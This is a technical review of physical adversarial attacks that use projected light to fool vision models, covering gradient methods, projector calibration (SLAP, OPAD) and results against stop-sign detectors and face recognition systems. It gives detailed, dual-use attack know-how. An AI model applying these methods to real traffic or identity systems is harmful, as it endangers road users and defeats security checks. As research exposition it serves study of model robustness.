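# Projected light patterns that fool vision models when the attacker has full access to the model

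## How projected light reaches a vision model, and what full access gives an attacker

In a projector-based adversarial attack, the attacker projects a pattern of light onto a real object, such as a road sign, a face or a pane of glass, so that a computer vision model misreads a photograph of the scene. The attacker does not touch the objects or edit the image file. The model may be a classifier that names the main object in an image, an object detector that draws boxes around objects, or a segmentation network that assigns a class to every pixel.

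An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate how each pixel of the photograph should change to cause an error, but can change those pixels only indirectly, through the projector. The projector controls only some of the light that falls on the scene, and the surfaces, the room lighting and the camera all affect how that light appears in the image.

Papers on these attacks often use the term "structured light", which has two meanings. Broadly, it means any deliberately designed illumination. *Optical Adversarial Attack* (Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan, 2021) uses "structured illumination" in this sense, for patterns computed to change how an object looks. In 3D scanning, the term is narrower. A scanner projects known stripes, or fringe patterns, onto a surface, and software calculates the surface's shape from how the stripes bend in the camera image. The projector is part of the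 victim's equipment, and the scanner needs its light to measure shape. With an ordinary camera, the only designed light in the scene is the attacker's.

### Adversarial examples and full model access

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to make a machine learning system produce a wrong output. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), adds that the altered input stays similar to the original by some measure of distance. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong answer the attacker chose beforehand.

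Full model access, or the white-box setting, means the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it. Some definitions, such as NIST's, also include access to the training data, but the attacker does not need it to compute gradients.

Researchers deliberately give attackers this much access. The main reason, according to NIST, is to test a system against the worst case. Random testing is poor at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. An attacker with gradients can search for the failure directly. Carlini and colleagues also invoke Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule cryptographers have followed since 1883, which says that a design must remain safe even when the enemy knows how it works. A model that withstands a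 fully informed attacker should also withstand a less informed one, but the reverse does not hold. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the general point that when a white-box attack fails, a damaging input may still exist that the search missed. The robustness that researchers measure is therefore an upper bound on the true worst-case figure.

Public weights make full access a more realistic assumption. *Learning From the Best* (2026) analyses 66,909 models from Hugging Face, which it describes as a central platform for sharing and reusing trained models. *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (2025) counts 22,055 vision models under four task labels, including 1,381 for image segmentation. Many products start from such a model. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025)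 call it standard practice to use a public pre-trained network as the backbone, the shared part that turns an image into features, and add a small task-specific part on top. Their attacks disrupted both classification and segmentation using gradients computed through the public backbone alone.

An attacker who has only the public model from which a target was fine-tuned does not have full access to the target. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, attacked networks fine-tuned from the Segment Anything Model, a public segmentation model, using only the public weights. They point out that fine-tuning can leave the original and fine-tuned networks with very different gradients, so the best change to the input for one is no longer the best for the other. Such an attack relies on transfer, which means that a pattern works against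 a model the attacker did not optimise it on.

Known attackers outside the laboratory mostly use cruder methods. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector for phishing web pages had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation.

### From projector pixel to camera pixel

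The attacker's only free choice is the projection pattern, the image that goes to the projector. Call it x: a grid of red, green and blue values, each between 0 and 1. The projector converts these values into light. That light lands on surfaces that lamps or daylight already illuminate, and each surface absorbs part of it and reflects the rest. The camera collects the reflected light and turns it into an image I, which goes to the model. As an equation:

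I = C(a + P(x), s)

Here a is the ambient light, P is the projector, s is the scene with its shapes and materials, and C is the camera. The project-and-capture process is everything between x and I.

Gnanasambandam and colleagues describe the process for a single pixel, where the camera records V · M(x) + b. M is the projector's nonlinear response to its input, x. V is a three-by-three matrix that describes how the projector's red, green and blue light mix on their way from the surface into the camera's three colour channels. b is the contribution of the background lighting. V and b vary across the scene because surfaces such as a red label and a white wall reflect light differently.

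In a made-up example with one colour channel, the attacker sends the value 0.5, the projector's response curve turns it into 0.22 of full brightness, the surface returns 60% of that to the camera, and the background contributes 0.30. The camera records 0.6 × 0.22 + 0.30, or about 0.43. An attacker who assumed the projector's response was linear would have expected 0.60.

The same example shows the limits of what a projector can do. The pixel reads 0.30 with the projector dark and 0.90 at full power. No pattern can produce 0.20, because a projector only adds light. If sunlight raises the background to 0.80, the range shrinks to between 0.80 and 1.00, where the camera saturates. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) identifies this sensitivity to surrounding light as the factor that limits optical attacks in practice.

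A projector can only add light, but attackers can partly work around this limit. Gnanasambandam and colleagues first light the whole object evenly, then vary the light up and down from that level. For a real stop sign outdoors, they set the even level at 140 on a scale of 255. Where the pattern drops below 140, the sign looks darker than its surroundings, though never darker than it would under the background light alone. The drawback is that the even light makes the object visibly brighter than it is with the projector off.

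Projection also blurs fine detail. Each projector pixel spreads over a small patch of the surface, and the patch is larger where the surface is out of focus or at an angle. The camera lens spreads the light again, so a pattern that alternates between light and dark at every pixel may appear as an even grey in the image. Wang and colleagues note that cameras are unlikely to record extreme differences between neighbouring pixels accurately, and that many designers of physical attacks therefore add a smoothness penalty, which pushes the optimisation towards broader patches of colour. Areas that the projector's light cannot reach receive none of the pattern.

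### What the weights provide

An attacker who could edit the camera image directly would need a loss L, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Backpropagation, the procedure developers use to train neural networks, can also compute the gradient of L with respect to the image. For each colour value of each pixel, this gradient gives the rate at which L would rise if that value increased slightly.

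Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

I′ = I + ε · sign(∇L(I))

The attack moves every value in the image by the same small amount ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that such faint changes have a strong effect because they add up. If a model responds roughly linearly, with n inputs and weights of average size m, then shifting each input by ε in the worst direction changes the response by ε·m·n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. With ε at 0.007 and an illustrative average weight of 0.01, the total shift is about 10.5, although no single value has changed visibly. Random noise of the same strength has little effect because its positive and negative contributions tend to cancel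 out. The attack depends on getting the signs right, so access to the gradient helps the attacker greatly, and distortion between projector and camera can badly weaken a pattern.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it in essentially this form:

Iₜ₊₁ = Π[Iₜ + α · sign(∇L(Iₜ))]

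The step size α is smaller than the total allowance ε, and the attacker recomputes the gradient after each step. Π moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest point inside it. Mathematicians call this a projection, but it has nothing to do with projecting light. Pulfer and colleagues, for instance, ran 50 steps and let no value move by more than 8/255.

Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The images were small and came from the MNIST and CIFAR10 datasets. They acknowledged that there might be isolated worse cases that gradient methods do not find.

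### What the weights do not provide

A projector attack must change x, and the loss depends on x only through the camera image. The chain rule of calculus splits the gradient that the attacker wants into two factors:

dL/dx = (dL/dI)(dI/dx)

Full model access gives the attacker the first factor. The attacker photographs the scene once, runs the photograph through the model, and uses backpropagation to find the direction in which each camera pixel should change. The second factor describes how each camera pixel responds to each value in the projection pattern. It depends on the room and can't be determined from the model's weights. For example, the first factor may show that a spot in the photograph should turn redder, but not which projector pixel lights that spot or how strongly the surface there reflects red.

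The attacker could measure the second factor by slightly raising one value in the pattern, projecting the result, taking a photograph and noting what changed. A colour pattern of 256 by 256 pixels has 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 values, and each needs its own photograph. Huang and Ling (2020) give this count for a single gradient step in *SPAA*. At one photograph per second, the step would take about 55 hours. Fifty steps, as in the digital attack by Pulfer and colleagues, would take almost 114 days, during which neither the scene nor the daylight could change. A camera running at 30 frames per second would cut each step to under two hours, but the sensor's noise can easily hide a slight change in one projector pixel.

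The search for a pattern has to respect the limits of the projector and the scene while it runs. If the attacker instead runs PGD on the photograph and then looks for a pattern that produces the altered image, often no such pattern exists. For example, the altered image may need a pixel at 0.20 where the scene allows nothing below 0.30. Gnanasambandam and colleagues enforce the limits after every step by converting the current image into projector values, clipping those values to the range from 0 to 1, and converting them back into an image.

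An attacker can get both the gradient and the limits from a differentiable scene model, a computable approximation of the project-and-capture process that gradients can pass through. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys closely related attacks in computer graphics, which send gradients through a rendering program, the software that draws a 3D scene, and apply the same chain rule to shapes, textures and lights. It counts 15 works that manipulated textures and two that manipulated illumination, and attributes the scarcity of lighting attacks to a lack of tools for realistic control of light across a whole scene.

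### Patterns for a scene that varies

Even a good scene model describes one moment. The camera may shift, a cloud may pass, and sensor noise differs in every frame. Expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, optimises a pattern for its average effect over many such changes. For a projector attack the goal becomes:

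maximise over x the average of L(t(Î(x))), with t drawn at random from T

Î(x) is the image the scene model predicts, t is one random change, such as a blur or a shift in brightness, and T is the set of changes the attacker wants the pattern to survive. At each gradient step, the attacker draws new samples from T and averages their gradients. Wang and colleagues list ranges that designers of physical attacks commonly use: rotation of up to 15 degrees either way, brightness shifts of up to a quarter of the scale, and contrast between 0.5 and 1.5 times the original.

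Athalye and colleagues tested the idea on Inception v3, an image classifier from 2015. In a digital test, where simulated images go straight to the model, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label to 96.4% of randomly transformed copies on average. In a physical test, which used photographs of a 3D-printed turtle and baseball, it labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59 of 100. Neither test used a projector, but the same two kinds of test recur throughout the work on projected light.

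Athalye and colleagues observed that robustness to a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, which for a projector means a brighter or more conspicuous pattern. EOT also depends on the attacker's guess about what will vary. If T covers noise and brightness but the model of the surface colours is wrong, averaging over T does not correct the error.

### Measuring the damage to a segmentation

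A classifier's answer is right or wrong, so a success rate describes an attack well enough. Semantic segmentation produces a map of labels, one per pixel, and an attack can spoil part of the map while leaving the rest intact. (The loss L then combines one term per pixel.) Researchers need a measure of how much of the map survives. Take an image of four by four pixels in which 1 means glass and 0 means anything else:

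| Row | True map | Predicted map under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 1 1 0 | 0 1 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 1 1 0 | 0 1 1 0 |
| 3 | 0 1 1 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 4 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 |

The true glass region has six pixels and the predicted one has five, with three in common. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the shared area by the total area the two regions cover, so the score here is 3/8, or 0.375. IoU ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect prediction. Many papers report the mean IoU over all classes. The background class in this grid scores 8/13, about 0.62, so the mean is about 0.50, noticeably higher than the score for glass alone.

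Mean absolute error takes the difference between prediction and truth at every pixel, ignores the sign, and averages the results. The model has missed three glass pixels and wrongly labeled two others as glass, so the error is 5/16, or about 0.31. The measure also works on a network's unrounded output. If the network gives a real glass pixel a glass probability of 0.7, the error at that pixel is 0.3. A successful attack lowers IoU and raises mean absolute error.

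Mean absolute error and IoU can make the same damage look very different. If the same five mistakes occurred around the same small piece of glass in an image of 100 by 100 pixels, mean absolute error would fall to 0.0005, because it would be averaged over thousands of correct background pixels, but the IoU for glass would stay at 0.375.

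## 2018 to 2020: from trial and error to a fitted colour model

### Searching with the projector running

An attacker who cannot calculate how the camera image responds to the projector can still project one pattern after another and keep whichever works best. Nichols and Jasper (2018), in *Projecting Trouble*, did this with a projector and webcam in an office. They fixed a printed picture of a horse to the wall and projected a black square containing one coloured pixel. After each projection, the webcam photographed the scene and a classifier trained on the ten classes of CIFAR10 scored the photograph. The search lowered the classifier's probability for "horse" from 98% to 22%.

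They adapted the method from a digital attack that Su, Vargas and Sakurai described in *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017). Each candidate is a pixel defined by five numbers: its horizontal and vertical position, and its red, green and blue values. Differential evolution, a search method loosely modelled on natural selection, starts with a random population of candidates. It makes a new one by picking a candidate at random and adding a fraction of the difference between two others. If the fraction is one half and the three pixels are in columns 10, 20 and 14, the new pixel goes in column 10 + 0.5 × (20 − 14) = 13. The other four numbers follow the same rule. The search then compares the new candidate with an existing one and keeps the better of the two. It needs only the model's output probabilities, so an attacker could run it without the weights.

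The "one pixel" is a projector pixel, which covers a patch on the wall that spans many camera pixels. Nichols and Jasper found that light on the background alone could change the prediction considerably.

They repeated the attack on a toy car. The classifier gave it 89% for automobile and 11% for truck before the attack, and 43% and 57% under the projected light. One picture and one toy are thin evidence, so they then tested ten figurines, one for each class. They added two controls, plain white light from the projector and white light with one pixel of random colour and position. The attack affected the classifier's output for six figurines, and the table gives the average probability of the correct class for each.

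| Figurine | No projection | White light | Random pixel | Searched pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1.000 | 0.151 | 0.114 | 0.133 |
| Cat | 0.990 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| Deer | 0.999 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.473 |
| Dog | 0.993 | 0.512 | 0.482 | 0.386 |
| Frog | 0.888 | 0.008 | 0.030 | 0.071 |
| Truck | 1.000 | 0.832 | 0.818 | 0.826 |

The scores for the automobile, bird, horse and ship stayed at about 1.000 under every projection. For the other six, plain white light caused most of the drop, and the search clearly improved on it only for the dog. This comparison understates the search a little, because its average covers all 200 candidates it tried, including poor ones, while each control had 20 photographs. But even for the dog, the best searched pixel lowered the score to 0.123, close to the 0.136 from the best of the 20 random pixels. A drop in a classifier's score under projected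 light is therefore weak evidence that a computed pattern works, unless the experiment also tests unoptimised light.

The search also scales badly. A couple of hundred photographs are enough to search over five numbers, but a full colour pattern of even 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072. Each photograph returns only one score, so the attacker can't tell which of those numbers helped. Huang and Ling reran the one-pixel search as a baseline for their own projector attack. It took about a minute per image and 33 minutes to attack three classifiers, and it rarely produced a wrong label chosen in advance. More computers would not have helped much, because one projector can show only one candidate at a time.

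### Gradients through simulated lighting

Two groups used simulated scenes instead of photographs of real ones. Their papers first circulated in 2017 and 2018 and appeared at conferences in 2019. Both computed gradients through a renderer to find how changes to the scene affect the image, which can't be calculated from the model's weights alone.

*Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2017) attacked two classifiers on 233 rendered images of everyday objects. Zeng and colleagues represented the lighting with an environment map, which stores how much light arrives from each direction, and let no pixel change by more than 18 levels out of 255. Changing the lighting fooled AlexNet, an older and simpler network, in 29.61% of cases and ResNet-34 in 14.16%. Changing the pixels directly fooled both almost every time. The successful lighting attacks altered the image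 about five times as strongly as the pixel attacks. Zeng and colleagues explain that each lighting value affects many pixels, so an attacker cannot change one pixel without changing others.

They also worked backwards, first computing a successful pixel attack on AlexNet and then searching for lights, surface angles and materials that would reproduce the altered image. The reproduced image kept the wrong label in only eight cases. An attacker who first computes the ideal photograph and then looks for a projection pattern to produce it faces the same difficulty.

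Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, described the light around an object with spherical harmonics, smooth patterns of brightness over a sphere that add together to form more complex lighting. They used 49 patterns for each of three colours, so 147 numbers described the lighting. An attack usually took fewer than ten gradient steps and finished in seconds. Lighting optimised for one camera view fooled the classifier in 29.4% of new views, and lighting optimised for five views fooled it in 64.2%.

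Both attacks were tested only on a computer, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledged that their findings still needed testing in real scenes. Liu and colleagues used a real projector, but only to test a defence. They took 500 photographs of oranges under varied projected light and gave them to classifiers with different training. Ordinary classifiers recognised the oranges in 4.6% of the photographs on average. Adding rendered images with random lighting to the training raised this to 40.4%, and adding images with adversarial lighting raised it to 65.8%. Every photograph was taken under projected light, so the 4.6% does not show how much of the failure the light caused.

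The simulations also did not closely model a projector. A sum of 147 smooth lighting patterns can represent a bright window or a coloured lamp, but not a focused image with sharp edges. The renderer used by Liu and colleagues assumed distant lights and matt surfaces, and left out light bouncing between objects. It also required a 3D model of the object, which an attacker facing a real scene would have to build. Hull and colleagues, surveying the field in 2024, found that attacks of this kind still changed only basic lighting properties, such as intensity and position, and left out shadows, colour and the shape of the light.

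### Calibrated patterns on faces

In *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, Nguyen, Arora and colleagues (2020) used a model's gradients to compute light patterns, which they cast with a real projector. A face recognition network turns a photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that two photographs of the same person produce similar lists. The system accepts a match when the similarity passes a threshold. Nguyen and colleagues had full access to two public networks, FaceNet and SphereFace. To impersonate someone, they computed a change to the attacker's photograph that would bring its embedding closer to the target's. To avoid recognition, they computed a change that would move it away from the attacker's own embedding.

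A person's head moves, so the pattern had to tolerate shifts, rotations and changes of size. Nguyen and colleagues wanted to generate patterns in close to real time, and expectation over transformation was too slow, so they blended the transformed photographs into one average image. Each step then used only two losses, one for the average image and one for the original photograph. They acknowledge that a pattern suited to the average face may not suit every position of the real one.

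Two calibrations connected the computed pattern to the projector. For position, they marked three or four matching points on the face in two photographs, one taken before projection and one during it, or let software find facial landmarks such as the eyes. The matched points gave them a matrix that moved the pattern to the right part of the face. For colour, they needed projector values x that would produce the computed change d in the camera image. With G for the projector and C for the camera, the requirement is:

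C(G(x)) = d, and therefore x = (C∘G)⁻¹(d)

They estimated this inverse by regression on digital colours paired with their appearance in the physical setup. The derivation assumes that the camera's response to two lights together equals the sum of its responses to each. Ordinary cameras only roughly satisfy this, because they compress bright tones and eventually saturate.

The colour correction came after the optimisation, so the pattern was chosen without accounting for the projector's limits. The published algorithm can produce patterns that require parts of the face to become darker, which is impossible by adding light. The software also let the experimenters adjust the projector's brightness and colour intensity by hand when the automatic calibration was inadequate.

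The physical tests involved 50 people in a room with fixed lighting. Each attempt lasted about 30 seconds, while the subject moved their head naturally. The researchers set the recognition threshold so that the system would wrongly accept about one stranger in 10,000. They did not have the weights of one commercial system, so they relied on attacks built against FaceNet transferring to it.

| Task | FaceNet | SphereFace | Commercial system |
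|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonate the actor Rowan Atkinson | 23 of 25 | 21 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Impersonate one of three other famous people | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 | not tested |
| Impersonate the five most similar faces in a database | 44 of 50 | 39 of 50 | not tested |
| Avoid recognition | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

An impersonation counted as a success if any image from the 30 seconds passed the threshold. This rule is generous, but chance cannot explain the results for a fixed target. In 300 independent comparisons with a stranger, the probability of at least one false match would be only about 3%, and the attack on FaceNet succeeded in 92% of attempts. The figures for avoiding recognition are harder to interpret because bright light on a face might defeat recognition without any computed pattern, as white light defeated Nichols and Jasper's classifier. Nguyen and colleagues report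 no control test with unpatterned light.

Some attempts failed because the light covered so much of the face that the system no longer detected a face. Patterns confined to the cheeks or forehead worked better. Strong room lighting, extreme head poses and an unfocused projector also caused failures. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure how often each type of failure occurred. How well such patterns survive a change of device or viewpoint remained an open question until researchers returned to it in 2025 and 2026.

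### The colour model in SLAP

*SLAP* (Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues, 2021) moved the colour correction into the optimisation. The name stands for "short-lived adversarial perturbations", because an attacker can switch a projector on for one passing car and off for the next. The main target was a stop sign, and the attack succeeded if the vision model no longer recognised it.

They began by measuring which colours the projector could produce on the sign. They filmed the sign without projection, then under one uniform projected colour after another. Three levels each of red, green and blue gave 27 colours. Sensor noise changes the recorded colours slightly from frame to frame, so they took the median of ten frames for each measurement. The camera also needed several frames to adjust to each new colour, so they left ten frames without projection between colours. The recording took less than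 two minutes.

Each measurement consisted of three colours: the surface's original colour, the projected colour, and the average colour the camera recorded where the projection hit the surface. For example, projecting blue onto the sign's red might produce a slightly purple red. Lovisotto and colleagues trained a small neural network with two hidden layers to predict the third colour from the first two, minimising the absolute difference between predicted and recorded colours. They reported an error below 1% per colour channel.

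The network is a very simple differentiable scene model. It captures how the sign's red and white areas respond differently to projected light. The red areas turned various shades of red, while the white areas could take on bluer tones. The network's inputs are colours but not positions, so it makes the same prediction for two red spots on the sign even if more of the projector's light reaches one of them. This matters little for a small, flat, evenly lit sign.

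With the colour model in place, gradients could flow from the vision model's output back to the projection pattern. In the notation used so far, with s for the sign's original appearance and Î(s, x) for its predicted appearance under pattern x, the optimisation is:

minimise over x the average of J(b + m(Î(s, x))) + λ‖Î(s, x) − s‖ + TV(x)

Here b is a road background, m is a random change of size, angle or position, and b + m(...) is the road scene with the altered sign in it. J measures how strongly the vision model recognises a stop sign. For a sign classifier, J is the probability of the stop-sign class, and for an object detector it is the sum of the stop-sign probabilities over all the boxes it proposes. The second term penalises large changes to the sign's appearance, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. TV, or total variation, is a smoothness penalty that adds up the differences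 between neighbouring parts of the pattern.

The averaging follows expectation over transformation. The training images showed the sign from up to 30 degrees off centre, tilted by up to five degrees, at heights or widths between 25 and 90 pixels, and slightly brighter or darker than the original. They also included the signpost, because detectors use it as a cue.

Lovisotto and colleagues divided the pattern into a grid of 25 by 25 cells of uniform colour, so the optimisation had to choose 25 × 25 × 3 = 1,875 values. They fitted the colour model once, from 27 projected colours, instead of taking a photograph for each value at every gradient step. The whole search then ran on a computer, and for the detector YOLOv3 it took less than ten minutes on one graphics card.

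### Indoor tests by light, distance and angle

The main physical test took place in a lecture theatre, with a real stop sign 60 centimetres across and a mid-range office projector two metres away. At full power the projector put about 800 lux of white light on the sign (lux measures how much light reaches a surface). The researchers varied the room light from 120 to 600 lux, and at each level they fitted a new colour model and used it to compute new patterns. For comparison, they give about 400 lux for a clear day at sunrise or sunset, 500 for an office, and 18,000 for a sunny day.

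The attack targeted two object detectors, YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN, and two traffic-sign classifiers, Gtsrb-CNN and Lisa-CNN. The table shows the percentage of video frames in which each model missed the stop sign under the pattern computed for that model. Each percentage is based on at least 3,438 frames.

| Room light (lux) | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | Gtsrb-CNN | Lisa-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
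| 180 | 99.9 | 91.0 | 85.7 | 100.0 |
| 300 | 96.5 | 14.0 | 48.0 | 100.0 |
| 440 | 49.5 | 3.3 | 43.7 | 97.4 |
| 600 | 17.8 | 0.4 | 7.2 | 57.5 |

(The paper's separate test of defences gives somewhat higher figures for the two classifiers, such as 90.5% for Gtsrb-CNN at 180 lux.)

At 120 lux, the projector's light could be nearly seven times as bright as the room's, but at 600 lux it could be only a third brighter. Brighter rooms narrowed the range of colours the projector could produce on the sign, so the optimisation returned worse patterns even before projection. The attack's success rate against Mask R-CNN fell sharply between 180 and 300 lux, while Lisa-CNN still failed in most frames at 600 lux. The Lisa-CNN figures slightly overstate the attack's success, because the model already missed some unaltered signs.

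The videos covered distances from one to twelve metres and angles up to 30 degrees on either side. At 120 lux the patterns worked across almost all of this range, except that Mask R-CNN recognised the sign more often at short distances. Lovisotto and colleagues observed that Mask R-CNN sometimes identified a stop sign from a faint reflection in a window, or from its octagonal outline alone, which remains when a projector recolours the sign's face.

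Lovisotto and colleagues fitted the colour model with a webcam and filmed the attack with a phone. The patterns therefore still worked after at least one change of camera, although both cameras were ordinary consumer devices.

The main experiment had no plain-light control like the one Nichols and Jasper used, but tests of transfer between models partly fill the gap. At 120 lux, patterns computed for either detector never fooled Gtsrb-CNN, while the pattern computed for Gtsrb-CNN fooled it in 99.9% of frames. The pattern therefore had to suit the model, since light from the same projector was not enough. The evidence for the detectors is less clear. Patterns computed for the two sign classifiers made YOLOv3 miss the sign in 29.4% and 40.5% of frames, and Mask R-CNN in 28.1% and 37.0%. Some of these misses may be due to true transfer and some to the effect of any bright, blotchy light on a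 sign. Patterns computed for the detectors themselves did far better.

At this light level, patterns made for Mask R-CNN fooled YOLOv3 in 98.7% of frames, and patterns made for YOLOv3 fooled Mask R-CNN in 73.4%. Patterns made for either detector also caused Google's commercial image-recognition service to miss the sign in every frame tested. That test used one frame per second, taken only within six metres because the service missed most unaltered signs beyond that distance. At 300 lux, the YOLOv3 patterns fooled Mask R-CNN in only 3.6% of frames.

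### The road test

Lovisotto and colleagues also tested the attack on a phone camera in a moving car, on a private road shortly before sunset. The light on the sign measured about 120 lux, and the projector again stood about two metres from it. The car approached at 10 to 15 kilometres per hour with its headlights on, and the phone filmed the sign from 18 metres away until it left the frame at about seven metres. The team reused the patterns they had computed indoors for 120 lux, without remeasuring the colours on site.

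The attack succeeded in 100% of frames against both sign classifiers and in over 77% against Mask R-CNN and YOLOv3. The classifiers' task was easier because, unlike the detectors, they did not have to find the sign in the full picture. Sign classifiers take a close-up of a sign as input, so the researchers marked the sign's position by hand and used tracking software to crop it from each frame.

Percentages of frames are also weak evidence of whether a car would have stopped. At 15 kilometres per hour, a car covers the filmed stretch of 11 metres in about 2.6 seconds. YOLOv3 needs 22 milliseconds per image, so it could process about 120 images in that time. If it found the sign in 23% of them, a driving system would still receive about 28 detections. Whether that is enough depends on how the system combines successive frames, which the experiment did not test because it ran the vision models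 on their own.

Mask R-CNN is the only one of the four models that also performs segmentation. It draws a labelled box around each object and marks which pixels inside the box belong to the object. Lovisotto and colleagues used only the labelled boxes. They counted a frame as a success if no box was labelled "stop sign" with a score above 0.6, and they did not compare the pixel masks with the sign's true shape or calculate IoU. The figures of 97.1% indoors and over 77% on the road are therefore detection results. They do not measure how accurately a network would outline an object that it still recognised under projected light, or how a semantic segmentation network would label the pixels.

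Lovisotto and colleagues estimated that stronger projectors could put the same 800 lux on the sign from 7.5 or 13 metres away, but they did not test those distances. Even with these projectors, daylight would limit the attack to dark overcast days and the hours around sunrise and sunset.

They also photographed successful attacks on a give-way sign and a bottle at 180 lux, in a smaller trial for which they reported no success rates. Traffic signs are easier targets than most objects because they are flat and reflect light strongly. The team only had to correct the pattern's perspective to line it up with the stop sign. A curved or uneven object would distort the pattern in ways that a model of colour alone cannot predict, so the attacker would also have to account for the object's shape.

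## 2020 to 2021: modelling the scene with equations or with a neural network

Two other attacks from the same period model each point of the scene separately, which SLAP's colour model does not. Gnanasambandam and colleagues built OPAD ("optical adversarial attack") by writing equations for the path of the light and measuring the unknowns from six photographs. Huang and Ling built SPAA ("stealthy projector-based adversarial attack") by training a neural network on 500 photographs to predict what the camera would record. Both methods give the attacker a differentiable model of the scene.

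### The equations and the six photographs behind OPAD

OPAD uses the single-pixel equation V · M(x) + b, with M for the projector's response, V for the colour mixing and b for the background light. If z = M(x) is the brightness of the light the projector emits, the camera's red value is:

g_R = V_RR·z_R + V_RG·z_G + V_RB·z_B + b_R

V_RG measures how strongly the projector's green light raises the camera's red value. Colours mix this way at every point of the scene. Purdue University's announcement of its researchers' work, *New advances in adversarial attack using computational optics* (2021), gives the example of a pure red signal that looks pink on the object.

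M is the same at every pixel, while V and b vary across the scene. To separate them, Gnanasambandam and colleagues adapted a calibration method that Grossberg and colleagues published in 2004 for making one object look like another.

Four of the six photographs measure the colour mixing. In one, the projector shows an even grey at 85 out of 255. In each of the other three, it raises one colour to 140 and keeps the other two at 85. If raising red increases the camera's red value at a pixel by 0.107 and its green value by 0.018, then V_GR is about one sixth of V_RR at that pixel. The background light is the same in both photographs, so it cancels out of the difference.

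The remaining two photographs help to measure the response curve. One shows an even grey at level 140, and the other shows all 256 brightness levels, repeated across the scene. Measuring the whole curve at every pixel would take 256 photographs. To avoid this, the researchers undo the colour mixing and then rescale each pixel's values so that grey 85 becomes 0 and grey 140 becomes 1. This removes the effect of the surface and the background, so a given projector level produces the same number on a red label as on a white wall. They can then combine pixels from the whole scene into one curve.

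The result is a mapping T from projector values to the camera image, and its inverse, T⁻¹. Both work best in the middle of the projector's range. Near full power, a small change in the input causes a large change in brightness, which makes the prediction unstable. Near black, brightness barely changes with the input, so a small error in the photograph becomes a large error in the estimated input. Gnanasambandam and colleagues therefore avoid both ends, so the attacker can use only part of the projector's specified range.

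### Adding the projector's limits to PGD

OPAD works with any gradient attack designed for digital images. Let g₀ be the photograph under even light and η the change the attacker makes to it. The goal is then:

maximise over η the score S(g₀ + η), with η in Ω and ‖η‖ < α

S is the vision model's score for the label the attacker wants, α limits the size of the change in the photograph, and Ω is the set of changes the projector can produce in this scene. After each PGD step, T⁻¹ converts the altered photograph into projector values, the attacker clips them to the range from 0 to 1, and T converts the result back into a photograph.

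The extra computation is small because V is a matrix multiplication and M is a lookup table. The equations treat each pixel separately and ignore blur. To compensate, Gnanasambandam and colleagues averaged the gradient over blocks of pixels, 8 by 8 in their main tests, and gave every pixel in a block the same update.

A made-up pixel shows how the limits work. It has only red and green, to keep the arithmetic short:

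g_R = 0.6·z_R + 0.1·z_G + 0.20

g_G = 0.1·z_R + 0.3·z_G + 0.10

Under the even light, both colours have a brightness of 0.22, so the camera records a red value of 0.354 and a green value of 0.188. The table shows three changes that PGD might specify.

| Requested red, green | Projector brightness needed (red, green) | Camera image after clipping (red, green) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.404, 0.188 | 0.31, 0.19 | 0.404, 0.188 |
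| 0.354, 0.110 | 0.27, −0.06 | 0.360, 0.127 |
| 0.354, 0.438 | 0.07, 1.10 | 0.344, 0.407 |

The projector can make the pixel redder, but it has to turn its green light down slightly, because the extra red light also raises the camera's green value. It can't lower the green value to 0.110 while keeping the red value at 0.354. The background alone gives a green value of 0.10, and the red light needed raises it to about 0.126, so the projector would have to emit a negative amount of green light. It also can't raise the green value to 0.438, because that would take more than full power.

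Clipping only approximates the nearest colour this projector can produce. For the request with green at 0.110, that colour is red 0.351 and green 0.125, which differs slightly from the clipped result because clipping treats each projector colour separately, while V mixes them.

To show that the projector's limits matter, Gnanasambandam and colleagues ran the one-step attack FGSM on a real cardigan with and without the constraint Ω. Without Ω, the attack produced a pattern with colours that the projector could not display.

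### A theoretical limit and its assumptions

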